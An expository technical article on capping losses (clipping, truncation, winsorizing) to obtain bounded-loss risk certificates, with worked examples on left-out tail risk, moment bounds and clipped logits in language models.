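# Capping losses to get a bounded-loss guarantee: clipping, truncation and winsorizing

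## Why guarantees need a limit on the loss, and what capping does

Capping, or clipping, replaces every value above a chosen threshold with the threshold itself. People use it to get guarantees about a model's average error because the standard theorems apply only when no single error can exceed a known limit, and several of the most common measures of error have no limit. The resulting guarantee covers only the capped error. How useful it is for the original error depends on how much of the original average comes from above the threshold.

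### Loss, risk and certificate

A loss L is a nonnegative number that measures how badly a model did on one case. For example, the 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk R = E[L] is the expected loss on a new case from the same source as the sample. An evaluator cannot observe R, because it is an average over every case the source could produce. The evaluator has only a sample of n cases and their average loss r, the sample mean.

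A certificate is an upper bound on a risk, computed from data, that fails with probability at most δ. For example, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes a guarantee that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The probability is over the random draw of the sample. The model's risk is fixed, but an unlucky sample can make the computed bound fall below it.

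Our running example is a team that tests a model on n = 10,000 independent cases. The model was fixed before the test began, and the team wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05.

The classical tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If every loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ r + B × √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With the team's numbers the square root comes to 0.0122. For the 0–1 loss, where B = 1, the certificate is therefore the sample mean plus about 0.012, and a model that erred on 8% of the test cases has a certified error rate of 9.2%. For a loss that can reach 10 the added margin is 0.12. For a loss that can reach 1,000 it is 12, and a model with a loss of exactly zero on all ten thousand cases would still get a certificate of 12. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so bringing it back to 0.012 would take a million times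 as many cases, ten billion in all.

Alquier's proof takes the exponential of t × n × (R − r) for some positive t. Because each loss lies in an interval of length B, the expected value of that exponential is at most exp(nt²B²/8). By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a), the probability that R exceeds r by more than s is then at most exp(nt²B²/8 − nts). The best choice of t is 4s/B², which gives exp(−2ns²/B²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin. The proof uses the bounded range only in the first step, to limit the expected exponential. Without a limit on the loss, that expectation may be infinite, and the proof then fails.

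No proof can give a reliable upper bound on the risk from the sample alone if the loss has no limit. Suppose the loss is 0 except in one case out of 100,000, where it is M. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 test cases all have a loss of 0, and then the sample mean is 0 for any M. The risk is M/100,000, which is 1 if M is 100,000 and 10,000 if M is a billion. A formula that uses only the sample must return the same number for both, and a large enough M makes the risk exceed that number. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem only because it uses a limit B that comes from outside the data.

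Finer inequalities can give a smaller margin. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) states one for bounded losses, the empirical Bernstein inequality. It uses the variance of the observed losses, and the range appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. If the losses can reach 1,000 but their standard deviation in the team's sample is only 1, the margin falls from 12 to about 1.26, of which 1.23 still comes from the range.

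The guarantee so far applies to one fixed model. If the team uses the same data to pick the best of M candidate models, log(1/δ) becomes log(M/δ). With a thousand candidates, this complexity term raises the margin for B = 1 from 0.012 to 0.022. A PAC-Bayes bound extends the guarantee to infinitely many candidates. It applies to a model drawn at random from a learned distribution, and its complexity term measures how far that distribution is from one fixed before seeing the data. In both cases, the margin is still proportional to the range B.

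### Losses without a limit

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. In nats (units of the natural logarithm), the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million. It grows without bound as the probability approaches zero, and at zero it is infinite. Language models and most classifiers train on this loss. Alquier remarks that log-likelihoods are rarely bounded, which rules out the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds.

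Squared error has the same problem when the quantity to predict can be arbitrarily large. An error of 10 gives a loss of 100, and an error of 1,000 gives a loss of a million. If the predictions and the true values both lie in a known interval, the loss has a limit, but that limit may be too large to be useful. For percentages between 0 and 100, the squared error can reach 10,000, and the team's margin would be 122.

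An assumption about the tail, meaning how often large losses occur, can replace a limit on the loss. The large values of a *sub-Gaussian* loss become rare at least as fast as those of a bell curve. Its exponential moment is therefore finite, which is enough to prove a bound much like Hoeffding's. A loss has a *heavy tail* when its large values are too frequent for the exponential moment to be finite, for instance when the probability of exceeding t falls only like a power of 1/t.

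A sample can tell us little about which kind of tail a loss has. John Tukey's *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. If we cut a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ from each end and move it to the middle, every moment becomes finite, but no sample of a practical size would distinguish the new distribution from the old. Capping avoids the question because the capped loss is bounded whatever the tail looks like.

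### Clipping, truncation and winsorizing

Take ten losses, already in order:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 2.5, 14

Their mean is 2.0, and the last one supplies 70% of it. There are three usual ways to deal with the large values.

*Clipping* at a threshold B replaces each loss L with min(L, B). *Truncation*, in the strict sense, sets every loss above B to zero. *Winsorizing* is clipping at a threshold taken from the sample, usually a quantile. Here it replaces the two largest losses with the third largest.

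| Procedure | What 2.5 and 14 become | Mean of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 and 14 | 2.00 |
| Clipping at B = 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.75 |
| Truncation at B = 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.35 |
| Winsorizing the two largest | 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.57 |

Clipping and truncation both give a loss between 0 and B, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to either. Clipping is safer because it counts every loss above B as B, whereas truncation counts it as 0. With B = 2, for example, a change to the model that raises a loss from 1.9 to 3 would improve the truncated average. Winsorizing sets its threshold from the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality needs a B fixed beforehand, so a winsorized mean does not give a guarantee without further argument.

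Many papers use these words loosely, so it helps to check the formula. Alquier's tutorial introduces "the truncation approach" by zeroing the losses above a threshold, but then states a theorem that uses min(L, B), which is clipping. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues do zero the losses above the threshold, but the tail term in their general lemma, as printed, is the integral of the probability that L exceeds t, for t from B upwards. That integral equals the expected excess E[max(L − B, 0)], which is the remainder for clipping. For the ten losses with B = 2, the average excess is (0.5 + 12)/10 = 1.25. Adding it to the clipped mean of 0.75 gives the true mean of 2.0, but adding it to the truncated mean of 0.35 gives only 1.6. With truncation, the remainder must also include B times the probability of exceeding B, which here is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

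### The identity behind every capped certificate

For any loss and any threshold,

L = min(L, B) + max(L − B, 0).

If L is at most B, the first term is L and the other is zero. If L is larger, the two terms are B and the excess over B. Taking expectations gives

R = R_B + T_B,

where R_B = E[min(L, B)] is the *capped risk* and T_B = E[max(L − B, 0)] is the *left-out risk*. The identity needs no assumption about the distribution, and it holds even when the risk is infinite.

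A theorem for bounded losses applies to the capped risk R_B but gives no information about T_B. Suppose the team clips its log loss at B = 10 and finds a clipped sample mean of 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality then gives R_B ≤ 0.42 with 95% confidence. If no loss can exceed 10, T_B is zero and the same bound holds for the full risk R. But if the model gives probability zero to an event that happens once in a million cases, R is infinite, while that event adds only 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 to R_B.

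The true risk R is never smaller than the capped risk R_B, so evidence that the capped risk is too high is also evidence that the true risk is too high. However, a low capped risk does not show that the true risk is low.

Bounding R therefore requires a separate argument for T_B. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) describes the method as a trade-off in which a higher threshold makes the tail term smaller and the range term larger. The identity does not determine how large T_B can be or where to set B.

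### Where the methods come from

The older tradition is robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad. Tukey credited the practice of pulling in extreme values to Charles P. Winsor, an engineer turned biostatistician whom he met in 1941, and named it Winsorizing. Winsor replaced an outlier with the nearest value that he did not seriously suspect. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) quotes Tukey's explanation that the size of an apparently wild observation is untrustworthy, but its direction, high or low, still deserves attention. That is a reason to prefer Winsorizing to trimming, which drops the extreme observations altogether.

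Tukey reported the view of Paul Olmstead, who had long experience with engineering data, that about 10% of it consists of "wild shots". Tukey noted that if these have three times the standard deviation of the rest, they contribute as much variance as the other 90% together. He also conceded that nobody can be sure from one body of data which values are wild shots, and that a statistician who calls a suspected one merely a large deviation will sometimes be right.

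Tukey proposed starting with symmetric distributions, because their mean, median and trimmed mean coincide, so cutting both ends equally does not change the quantity being estimated. Losses, however, have a floor at zero and a long tail only above. Capping lowers only the largest losses, so the capped risk is lower than the true risk whenever losses above B can occur.

The use of capping in PAC-Bayes bounds goes back to Alquier's doctoral thesis, *Transductive and inductive adaptative inference for regression and density estimation* (2006), which extended Olivier Catoni's theorems for classification, where the loss is bounded, to regression with a general loss. His *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2007) has an appendix on bounding the effect of truncation. In the version in Alquier's tutorial, the threshold is n/λ, where λ is a parameter of the bound, usually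 of order √n. For the team's 10,000 cases, λ = √n gives a threshold of 100. The bound is the sum of a part computed from the clipped losses and the expected excess over the threshold. This excess has been in the bound from the beginning, and the user must control it with some knowledge of how often large losses occur, because the computed part alone is a guarantee only for R_B.

The other feature is the reason for distrusting large values. Winsor suspected that they were mistakes, and if they are, capping brings the average closer to the correct value. If the 14 in the list of ten was a typo for 1.4, the correct mean is 0.74, and clipping at 2 gave 0.75. But in a test of whether a model is safe to use, the largest losses may be accurate records of its worst failures. A log loss of 14 means that the model assigned a probability below one in a million to something that then happened. If that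 entry is genuine, clipping discards 12 of its 14 units, even though it is the entry a safety reviewer would most want to see.

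## Choosing what to cap: the model's output, its probabilities or the loss

A loss is computed from the model's output and the actual outcome, so a team that wants a bounded loss can cap either the output or the loss itself. Capping the output means clipping the prediction if the model predicts a quantity, or clipping the probabilities or the scores behind them if it predicts probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the bounded loss in either case, but capping the output gives a guarantee about the modified model, while capping the loss gives one about the original model's capped loss.

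### Clipping a prediction

Suppose the loss is squared error and every label (the true value the model has to predict) lies in [−M, M]. Clipping the output replaces any prediction above M with M and any prediction below −M with −M.

If every label y lies in [−M, M], clipping a prediction t to that interval never increases the squared loss. If t > M, then y ≤ M < t, so (y − M)² ≤ (y − t)². The case t < −M is symmetric. The label and the clipped prediction both lie in an interval of length 2M, so the loss is at most (2M)² = 4M².

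With M = 1, a raw prediction of 7 for a label of 0.5 has a loss of 42.25, and clipping the prediction to 1 reduces the loss to 0.25. No loss can exceed 4, so the team's margin on 10,000 cases is 0.049. If the clipped model's average squared error on the test is 0.30, the team can say with 95% confidence that its expected squared error on a new case is at most 0.35. The left-out risk is zero, and the clip has made no prediction worse. M has to come from a known limit on the labels, such as the range of a grading scale, because a later label may exceed the largest one in the team's sample.

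Ingo Steinwart and Andreas Christmann turned this property into a general definition in their textbook *Support Vector Machines* (2008). A loss is *clippable* at M if clipping the prediction to [−M, M] never increases the loss, for any label and prediction. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) takes a simple test for convex losses from the book. A convex loss is clippable at M exactly when, for each label, some prediction in [−M, M] minimizes the loss over all predictions. A convex function does not decrease as one moves away from its minimum, so moving a prediction from outside the interval to the nearest edge cannot raise the loss.

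Squared error and the pinball loss both pass the test when the labels are bounded. The pinball loss penalises over- and underprediction at different rates and is used to estimate quantiles. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − yt), for a label y of +1 or −1 and a score t, reaches its minimum of zero at t = y, so it passes with M = 1.

*Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (Hang, Feng and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping the scores can increase the logistic loss. This loss is the log loss for two classes, log(1 + exp(−yt)), where y is the label (±1) and t is the score. It has no minimum because it keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises. Clipping the scores at ±3 reduces the loss on a mistake with a score of size 10 from 10 to 3.05, but raises the loss on a correct answer with a score of the same size from 0.00005 to 0.049.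 If all the scores are of size 10, clipping lowers the average loss only when the model errs on more than about 0.7% of cases.

Hang and colleagues mention a fix that resembles adding a little noise to the labels. For example, if the opposite label gets a weight of 1%, the modified logistic loss has its minimum at a score of about 4.6, so it can be clipped there. The drawback is that this changes the loss slightly.

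With a clippable loss, one can train a model without the clip, add it only when making predictions, and still get a bound for the clipped predictor. The usual methods choose a function that minimises the average training loss plus a complexity penalty. Hang and colleagues require only that the chosen function, once clipped, does at least as well on this sum as the best unclipped function. Any exact minimiser meets this requirement, because clipping never raises its training loss.

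Older work on regression uses the same method under the name truncation. In *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression* (2002), László Györfi and colleagues clip the fitted function at a level that may grow with the sample size n. A level that grows without limit eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so the method does not require knowing the range of the labels in advance, although a certificate at a given n still does.

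### Labels without a limit

Many measurements have noise that can in principle take any value, and the two-line proof fails for them. If the model outputs 5 and the label is 5, clipping the output to 1 raises the loss from 0 to 16. The loss is also unbounded, because the label can be arbitrarily far from the clipped output.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Wang and Wu (2024) consider labels equal to a target function with values in [−A, A] plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus the expected squared distance between the prediction and the target. Clipping the output to [−A, A] never increases that distance, so it never increases the expected error. The noise can still make the loss arbitrarily large, so they also cap the loss, half the squared error, at B²/2 for some B larger than 2A.

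They then bound the part above the cap. The clipped output and the target differ by at most 2A, so an error larger than B needs noise larger than B − 2A. For Gaussian noise this makes the left-out risk at most

2σ³B / ( √(2π) (B − 2A)² ) × exp( −(B − 2A)² / (2σ²) ).

Their recommended B is a constant times (2A + σ√(log n)). For the team's 10,000 cases, with A = σ = 1 and a constant of 1, B is 5.04 and the cap on the loss is 12.7. The margin for the capped loss is 0.155, and the left-out risk is at most 0.0044. Adding both to the sample mean of the capped loss gives a certificate for the full expected loss of the clipped model.

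The proof uses the cap on the loss, but removing it from the conclusion requires an assumption about the noise. If an instrument occasionally records a value in the wrong units, the noise is no longer Gaussian, and 0.0044 may be far too small.

### Clipping logits or probabilities

A classifier or language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Limiting how far apart the logits can be keeps every probability away from zero, which bounds the log loss.

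Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, use this in a proof about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of W tokens, and they clip every logit to [−M, M]. The lowest probability arises when one token has the logit −M and all the others have M:

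p = 1 / ( 1 + (W − 1) e^(2M) ) > e^(−2M) / W.

The log loss is therefore below log W + 2M. For W = 50,000 tokens and M = 5, this bound is 20.8 nats. The team's margin is 0.25.

The clip also limits how confident the model can be. The highest probability any token can have is 1 / (1 + (W − 1) e^(−2M)). With 50,000 tokens and M = 5, this is only 0.31, so the model loses at least 1.18 nats on every token, even one that is certain to come next. With M = 10, the highest probability is 0.9999, but the loss can reach 30.8 and the margin rises to 0.38. Unlike clipping a regression output, clipping logits can increase the loss. The sample mean includes this increase if the team computes it with the clip in place.

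Kong and colleagues bound the loss independently of the vocabulary size W. Their risk is the excess log loss, the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. They assume that the true logits also lie within [−M, M], so every true probability is below e^(2M)/W. W cancels in the ratio, whose logarithm is at most 4M. In their final bound, M multiplies the sampling-error term, which grows with network size and falls with the number of training documents.

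The weak point of the bound is its assumption about the true logits, which is least plausible for very improbable tokens, where the log loss is largest. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that real text usually allows only a small subset of tokens at each step, so most probabilities are negligible, and that their model of text cannot reproduce this without breaking its own limits.

Adding such a clip to a model that is already trained can distort its probabilities. Softmax gives the same probabilities when the same number is added to every logit, but this is no longer true if the logits are then clipped. For example, logits of 20, 12 and 11 give the first answer a probability above 0.999, but clipping them at 10 makes all three equal, so each answer gets one third. Kong and colleagues avoid this by including the clip in the network they train.

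*Box-constrained softmax* removes the problem by limiting the probabilities themselves. Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2026) define it in *Probability Bounding* as the distribution that maximises the usual softmax objective (the probability-weighted average logit plus the entropy) while keeping each probability between a lower and an upper limit. Each probability then either equals one of its limits or keeps its softmax ratio to the others that are not at a limit. For instance, logits of −1.5, 1 and −0.5 give softmax probabilities of 0.06, 0.77 and 0.17. If the second is limited to 0.6, the other two share the remaining 0.4 in their old ratio, which gives 0.11, 0.60 and 0.29. They prove that, when all classes have the same limits, this is equivalent to clipping the logits at limits that depend on the input.

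Their purpose is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They choose the two limits by minimising the loss on validation data. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, the limits reduced an uncorrected network's calibration error from 24.3% to 7.0% and left its classification error at 38.9%. They did not help on ImageNet-1K, because that network was already slightly underconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, reduced the calibration error on Tiny ImageNet to 2.6%, and adding the limits reduced it to 2.4%.

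The lower limit on the probabilities is useful for a certificate because if no probability can be below a, the log loss is at most log(1/a). Temperature scaling gives no such limit. But a procedure that tunes a for calibration may set it to zero, which leaves the log loss unbounded. The team also has to fix a before it looks at the test cases, so it needs separate data for tuning and for the certificate. If a is positive and fixed in advance, the team can write: "With 95% confidence, the expected log loss of the model with bounded probabilities is at most c."

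### Capping the loss

The team can also cap the loss and leave the model unchanged. This works for any loss, without access to the model's internals or knowledge of the range of the labels. In the earlier example of a log loss clipped at 10, the guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the expected value of min(L, 10) for this model is at most 0.42.

A capped loss can be smaller than the loss of a clipped prediction, though the two are easy to confuse. *Efficient Regularized Piecewise-Linear Regression Trees* (2019) considers labels in [−R, R] and a squared error capped at M, and describes the capped loss as the result of clipping the prediction at R + √M. With R = 1 and M = 4, the prediction is clipped at 3. For a label of −1 and a prediction of 10, the capped loss is 4, but the clipped prediction has a loss of (−1 − 3)² = 16. The capped loss therefore leaves out 12 units of the clipped model's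 squared error.

The same confusion arises with log loss when scoring code replaces probabilities below a floor p_min (covered in a later section) with p_min before taking the logarithm. If the model people use has no such floor, the code has capped the loss, even though the formula contains a clipped probability.

### Changing the predictor or changing the measure

Clipping a model's output, logits or probabilities produces a different model. If a team deploys that clipped model, the certificate covers the loss its users bear. Capping the loss leaves the model unchanged, so the certificate covers only the capped loss, while users bear the full loss, including any part above the cap B.

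Suppose two teams start from the same classifier, which gives an event a probability of one in a billion, and the event happens. The classifier's log loss is 20.7. The first team builds a probability floor of about 0.000045 into the model, takes the added probability from the other classes, and deploys the result. The second team deploys the original classifier and caps the loss at 10 in its evaluation. Both record a loss of 10, but only the first team's deployed model gave the event the corresponding probability of about 0.000045. An insurer using the second team's probabilities would have set premiums for a one-in-a-billion risk.

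Clipping a model's output changes the deployed model only if the clip runs in production. A team may certify a language model with clipped logits and then ship the unclipped one because it produces better text. The certificate then doesn't cover the shipped model, for which the team has at most changed how the loss is measured. The same happens if a company publishes a model's weights and other people run it without the clip.

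Capping the loss is enough on its own when the harm really stops at B. If a policy pays at most B per claim, the insurer's loss is min(L, B), so a certificate for the capped risk covers the insurer's entire loss. It does not cover the policyholder, who bears any loss above B.

Even when a model's output is clipped, the guarantee covers only the chosen loss, so a prediction within the allowed range can still lead to a harmful decision. Clipping can also hide a fault. On a scale that ends at 1, a raw output of 7 is a sign that something is wrong, but after clipping it looks like an ordinary 1. A team that deploys a clipped model should therefore record the raw outputs.

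| What the team caps | What becomes bounded | What the certificate is about | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output of a regression model | Squared error, at 4M², if labels lie in [−M, M] | The expected loss of the clipped model | The labels have a known range; the clip then never increases the loss |
| Logits or probabilities | Log loss, at log W + 2M for logits in [−M, M], or log(1/a) for a lowest probability a | The expected loss of the model with the clip in place | The team controls deployment, and the clip raises the average loss only a little |
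| The loss | min(L, B), at B | The expected capped loss of the unchanged model | The team cannot alter the model, the harm stops at B, or a separate bound on the left-out risk is available |
| The output and the loss | The capped loss of the clipped model | The full expected loss of the clipped model, once the left-out risk is added | The labels have no limit, but the team knows how often large noise occurs |

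## How much risk the cap leaves out

A team that caps the loss L at B without changing the model must also bound the risk the cap leaves out, T_B = E[max(L − B, 0)], to certify the full risk. This bound can be negligible or larger than the full risk, depending on what the team knows about how often large losses occur.

### The left-out risk as an area

Let P(L > t) be the probability that the loss exceeds t. Then

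T_B = ∫_B^∞ P(L > t) dt.

Suppose a case has a loss of 14 and the cap B is 10. The excess over the cap is 4, which is also the length of the range of t above 10 where the loss exceeds t. In every case, the excess equals the length of this range above B. The probability that the loss exceeds a given t is P(L > t), so integrating P(L > t) over all t above B gives the average excess, T_B.

On a graph of P(L > t) against t, the area under the curve is the risk R, and the part to the right of B is T_B, the risk the cap leaves out. The exceedance probability q_B is the height of the curve at B, so it does not determine T_B. If one case in 1,000 exceeds a cap of 10, T_B is 0.001 when the average loss in those cases is 11, and 1 when it is 1,010.

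### Exponential tails

Suppose the team knows that P(L > t) is at most exp(−t/s) for every t above B, where s is the scale of the tail. Integrating gives

T_B ≤ s × exp(−B/s).

With a cap of B = 10, the bound on the left-out risk is 0.000045 for a scale of s = 1, 0.013 for s = 2 and 0.68 for s = 5. The bound shrinks very fast as B grows, but it is just as sensitive to s. A team that assumes s = 1 when the true value is 5 may understate the left-out risk by a factor of 15,000.

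Sub-Gaussian tails fall even faster. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies algorithms that choose one of K options in each of T rounds and see a noisy reward each time. Its algorithm clips the rewards, and the proof uses the same tail integral to show that clipping shifts an option's mean reward by at most σ/(KT)⁶, where σ measures the spread of the noise. With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, that is σ × 10⁻²⁴, which is harmless if the rewards are in fact sub-Gaussian.

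### Bounds from a moment

The p-th moment of the loss is E[L^p]. A limit on a moment is a weaker assumption than an exponential tail, and it gives a weaker bound. The most common case is p = 2. If E[L²] is at most m_2, then

T_B ≤ m_2 / (4B).

The proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative. For any loss x,

(x − 2B)² ≥ 0, so x² − 4Bx + 4B² ≥ 0, so x − B ≤ x²/(4B).

The right-hand side is never negative, so max(x − B, 0) is also at most x²/(4B). Taking expectations of both sides gives the bound.

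The two sides are equal only when x is 0 or 2B, so the worst case is a loss that is always either 0 or 2B. Suppose the team's log loss has a second moment of at most 4 and the cap is 10. The left-out risk is then at most 0.1. A loss that is 20 in one case out of 100 and zero otherwise reaches this bound, since its second moment is 400 × 0.01 = 4 and its expected excess is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Losses far above 20 add less to the left-out risk under the same second-moment limit, because the square of a loss grows faster than its excess over the cap. For example, a loss of 1,000 can occur in at most four cases per million, which adds about 0.004.

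As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, the limit on the second moment already limits the risk without any test, because the mean is at most the square root of the second moment. For the team, this gives R ≤ 2. The test lowers the bound to 0.52, since the capped risk is at most 0.42 and the left-out risk is at most 0.1.

For a general p above 1, the same argument looks for the x at which (x − B)/x^p is largest. That point is x = pB/(p − 1), and the result is

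T_B ≤ (1/p) × ((p − 1)/p)^(p−1) × m_p / B^(p−1).

The constant in the bound is 0.25 for p = 2, 0.148 for p = 3 and 0.105 for p = 4. Doubling the cap halves the bound for p = 2 and divides it by eight for p = 4. As p approaches 1, the bound approaches m_1, so a limit on the mean alone gives a bound that doesn't shrink as the cap rises.

A more obvious derivation gives a larger constant. By Markov's inequality, P(L > t) is at most m_p/t^p. Integrating this from B upwards gives the bound m_p / ((p − 1)B^(p−1)), which for p = 2 is four times the bound above. This bound is looser because no single distribution reaches Markov's limit at every t, although for each t some distribution does.

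The sharper constant goes back to Alquier's thesis, where it appears in a different form. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* restates his construction, which subtracts the constant above times L^p/B^(p−1) from the loss and sets negative results to zero. The modified loss never exceeds B. For p = 2, this bound is L − L²/(4B) ≤ B, the inequality just proved.

### A heavy-tailed example

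Suppose a loss L has P(L > t) = t^(−1.5) for t ≥ 1 and P(L > t) = 1 for t below 1. The area under P(L > t) is 1 up to t = 1 and 2 beyond it, so the risk is 3. Clipping the loss at a cap B above 1 leaves out a risk of 2/√B. Truncation, which sets losses above B to zero, leaves out 3/√B.

| Threshold B | Cases above B | Clipping leaves out | Truncation leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.63 (21%) | 0.95 (32%) |
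| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.20 (7%) | 0.30 (10%) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.063 (2%) | 0.095 (3%) |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.020 (0.7%) | 0.030 (1%) |

Only one case in a thousand exceeds 100, yet a cap there removes 7% of the risk because those losses are so large. Their average excess over the cap is T_B/q_B = 2B, so losses above 100 average 300. With an exponential tail, the average excess would be s at every cap. To leave out only 1% of the risk in this example, the cap has to be about 4,400, and Hoeffding's margin on 10,000 cases is then 54. The next section deals with this conflict between leaving out little risk and keeping the margin small.

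The second moment of this loss is infinite, so m_2/(4B) gives no finite bound. Only moments of order below 1.5 are finite. With p = 1.25 the moment is 6, and the bound at B = 100 is about 1.0, five times the true value of 0.2. A bound on the tail itself is more useful. If the team knows that P(L > t) is at most C × t^(−α), with α above 1, then T_B is at most C / ((α − 1)B^(α−1)), and the bound is exact in this example. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) cites a 2019 theorem by Marchina that assumes a tail condition of this kind, with α between 1 and 2, and does not need a finite α-th moment.

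A cap can leave out more risk than in this example even when all the loss's moments are finite. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) explains that a finite exponential moment makes every ordinary moment finite, but the converse fails, and the log-normal distribution is the standard counterexample. A log-normal loss whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 has a mean of 7.4, and all its moments are finite. About one case in 94 exceeds 100, and capping there leaves out 1.75, or 24% of the risk. The second moment is 2,981, so the moment bound gives 7.45, slightly more than the whole risk. The size of the moment therefore matters far more for a certificate than whether it is finite.

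### Truncation leaves out more

Truncation leaves out B × q_B in addition to T_B, as in the list of ten losses in the first section. For the heavy-tailed loss at B = 10, this extra term is 10 × 0.032 = 0.32, which accounts for the difference between 21% and 32% in the table.

The share of the risk lost to truncation depends on the shape of the tail. Removing the largest 0.1% of cases loses 10% of the risk in the heavy-tailed example, but only 0.8% with an exponential tail of scale 1. *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian* (2026) draws the same contrast for the variance. Removing a small fraction of a sub-Gaussian distribution distorts its mean and covariance by an amount nearly proportional to that fraction, but the same fraction of a heavy-tailed distribution can hold a substantial share of the total variance.

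The March 2024 version of *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, omits the term B × q_B and gives T_B as the exact remainder for truncation. Their August 2024 monograph, based on Rodríguez-Gálvez's doctoral thesis, repeats the omission in both its bounds that hold on average and its PAC-Bayes bounds. The truncated average is lower than the clipped average by B × q_B in expectation, which is exactly the amount missing from the remainder, so truncation gains nothing from the lower average. Both texts present truncation as an improvement on Alquier's clipping because the truncated average can be much smaller and they give the remainder the same bound.

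The omission also affects the moment bound. If L exceeds B, then L is at most L^p/B^(p−1), so truncation leaves out at most m_p/B^(p−1). A loss just above B comes arbitrarily close to this limit, so the constant 1 cannot be reduced. Both texts print 1/(p − 1) instead, which is correct for p = 2, larger than necessary for p below 2, and too small for p above 2. For example, suppose a loss is just over 10 in one case out of 100 and zero otherwise, and truncation is at 10. The third moment is about 10, so the printed formula gives a bound of about 0.05 on the left-out part, which is actually about 0.1.

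Changing the constant to 1 fixes the bounds without changing the rate at which they shrink with n. With a new choice of threshold, the term that contains the moment grows by a factor of (p − 1)^(1/p), which is at most about 1.33. For p above 2, the version in the note that uses Alquier's modified loss is also correct, because it bounds the remainder by construction.

### Why the sample cannot supply the moment

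Averaging the squared losses in the test gives an unreliable estimate of m_2 for the bound m_2/(4B), because that average is itself a sample mean of an unbounded quantity and depends on rare large values even more than the average loss does. In the list of ten losses from the first section, the largest loss, 14, accounts for 70% of the mean and 96% of the mean square. The mean square is 20.5. With only the other nine cases, it would be 0.95, and the bound on the left-out risk would be about 20 times smaller.

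In the earlier example, the loss is M in one case out of 100,000 and zero otherwise. If a sample contains no losses of M, the estimated second moment is zero, whatever M is. The true second moment is M²/100,000.

An estimate of the moment is finite even when the true moment is infinite, so it doesn't reveal the problem. For example, a loss with tail t^(−1.5) has an infinite mean square, but the mean square of 10,000 cases is typically around 100. With that estimate, the formula gives a left-out risk of 0.025 at a cap of 1,000, but the true value is 0.063.

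Methods designed for heavy tails have the same requirement. Olivier Catoni's *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009) analyses an estimator that compresses large deviations from an initial guess, and its guarantee requires known bounds on the variance and on the error of that guess. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) shows that a suitably truncated mean performs well when the variance is infinite, but notes that the user must supply the order of a finite moment and a bound on its size. It notes a similar requirement for two well-known alternatives, the median of several group means and a later estimator of Catoni's.

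Recent theory has not removed the requirement either. The 2026 heavy-tail inequality mentioned above bounds the risk of a whole class of models, with a margin of order √(M_2 log(1/δ)/n), where M_2 is an assumed limit on the second moment. The limit has to hold for every model in the class, so a team choosing among a thousand candidates has to justify it for all of them, including those it would never deploy.

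A weaker assumption requires the limit only for the model that the training procedure returns. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* points out that this limit is harder to guarantee, because that takes knowledge of both the data and the training procedure, and that someone with this knowledge could use it to bound the risk directly. More generally, a moment assumption is worth making only when it is easier to justify than a direct assumption about the risk.

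### Where a moment assumption can come from

The most solid basis is a limit on the loss that follows from how the data arise. A contract may cap a payment, or a sensor may saturate at a known value. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses the related fact that when inputs come from a bounded domain, each model's loss can be bounded even though no single limit covers all models. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* describes a similar condition, in which the limit depends on the model.

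A limit K on the loss may be too large to help by itself. A linear model with 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and weights of up to 10 can predict 1,000, so with labels between −1 and 1 its absolute error can reach K = 1,001. Combining K with q_B, the probability that the loss exceeds the cap B, gives a more useful bound on the left-out risk, T_B ≤ (K − B) × q_B. If one case in 1,000 exceeds a cap of 10, the left-out risk may be as high as 0.99.

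Sometimes the training procedure keeps the loss small even though the class of models includes some with large losses. The note gives the example of data that lie in an unknown interval of length 1. A procedure that predicts the average of its training data predicts a value inside the interval, so its squared error is at most 1. Other constant predictions could lie anywhere, so their losses have no common limit.

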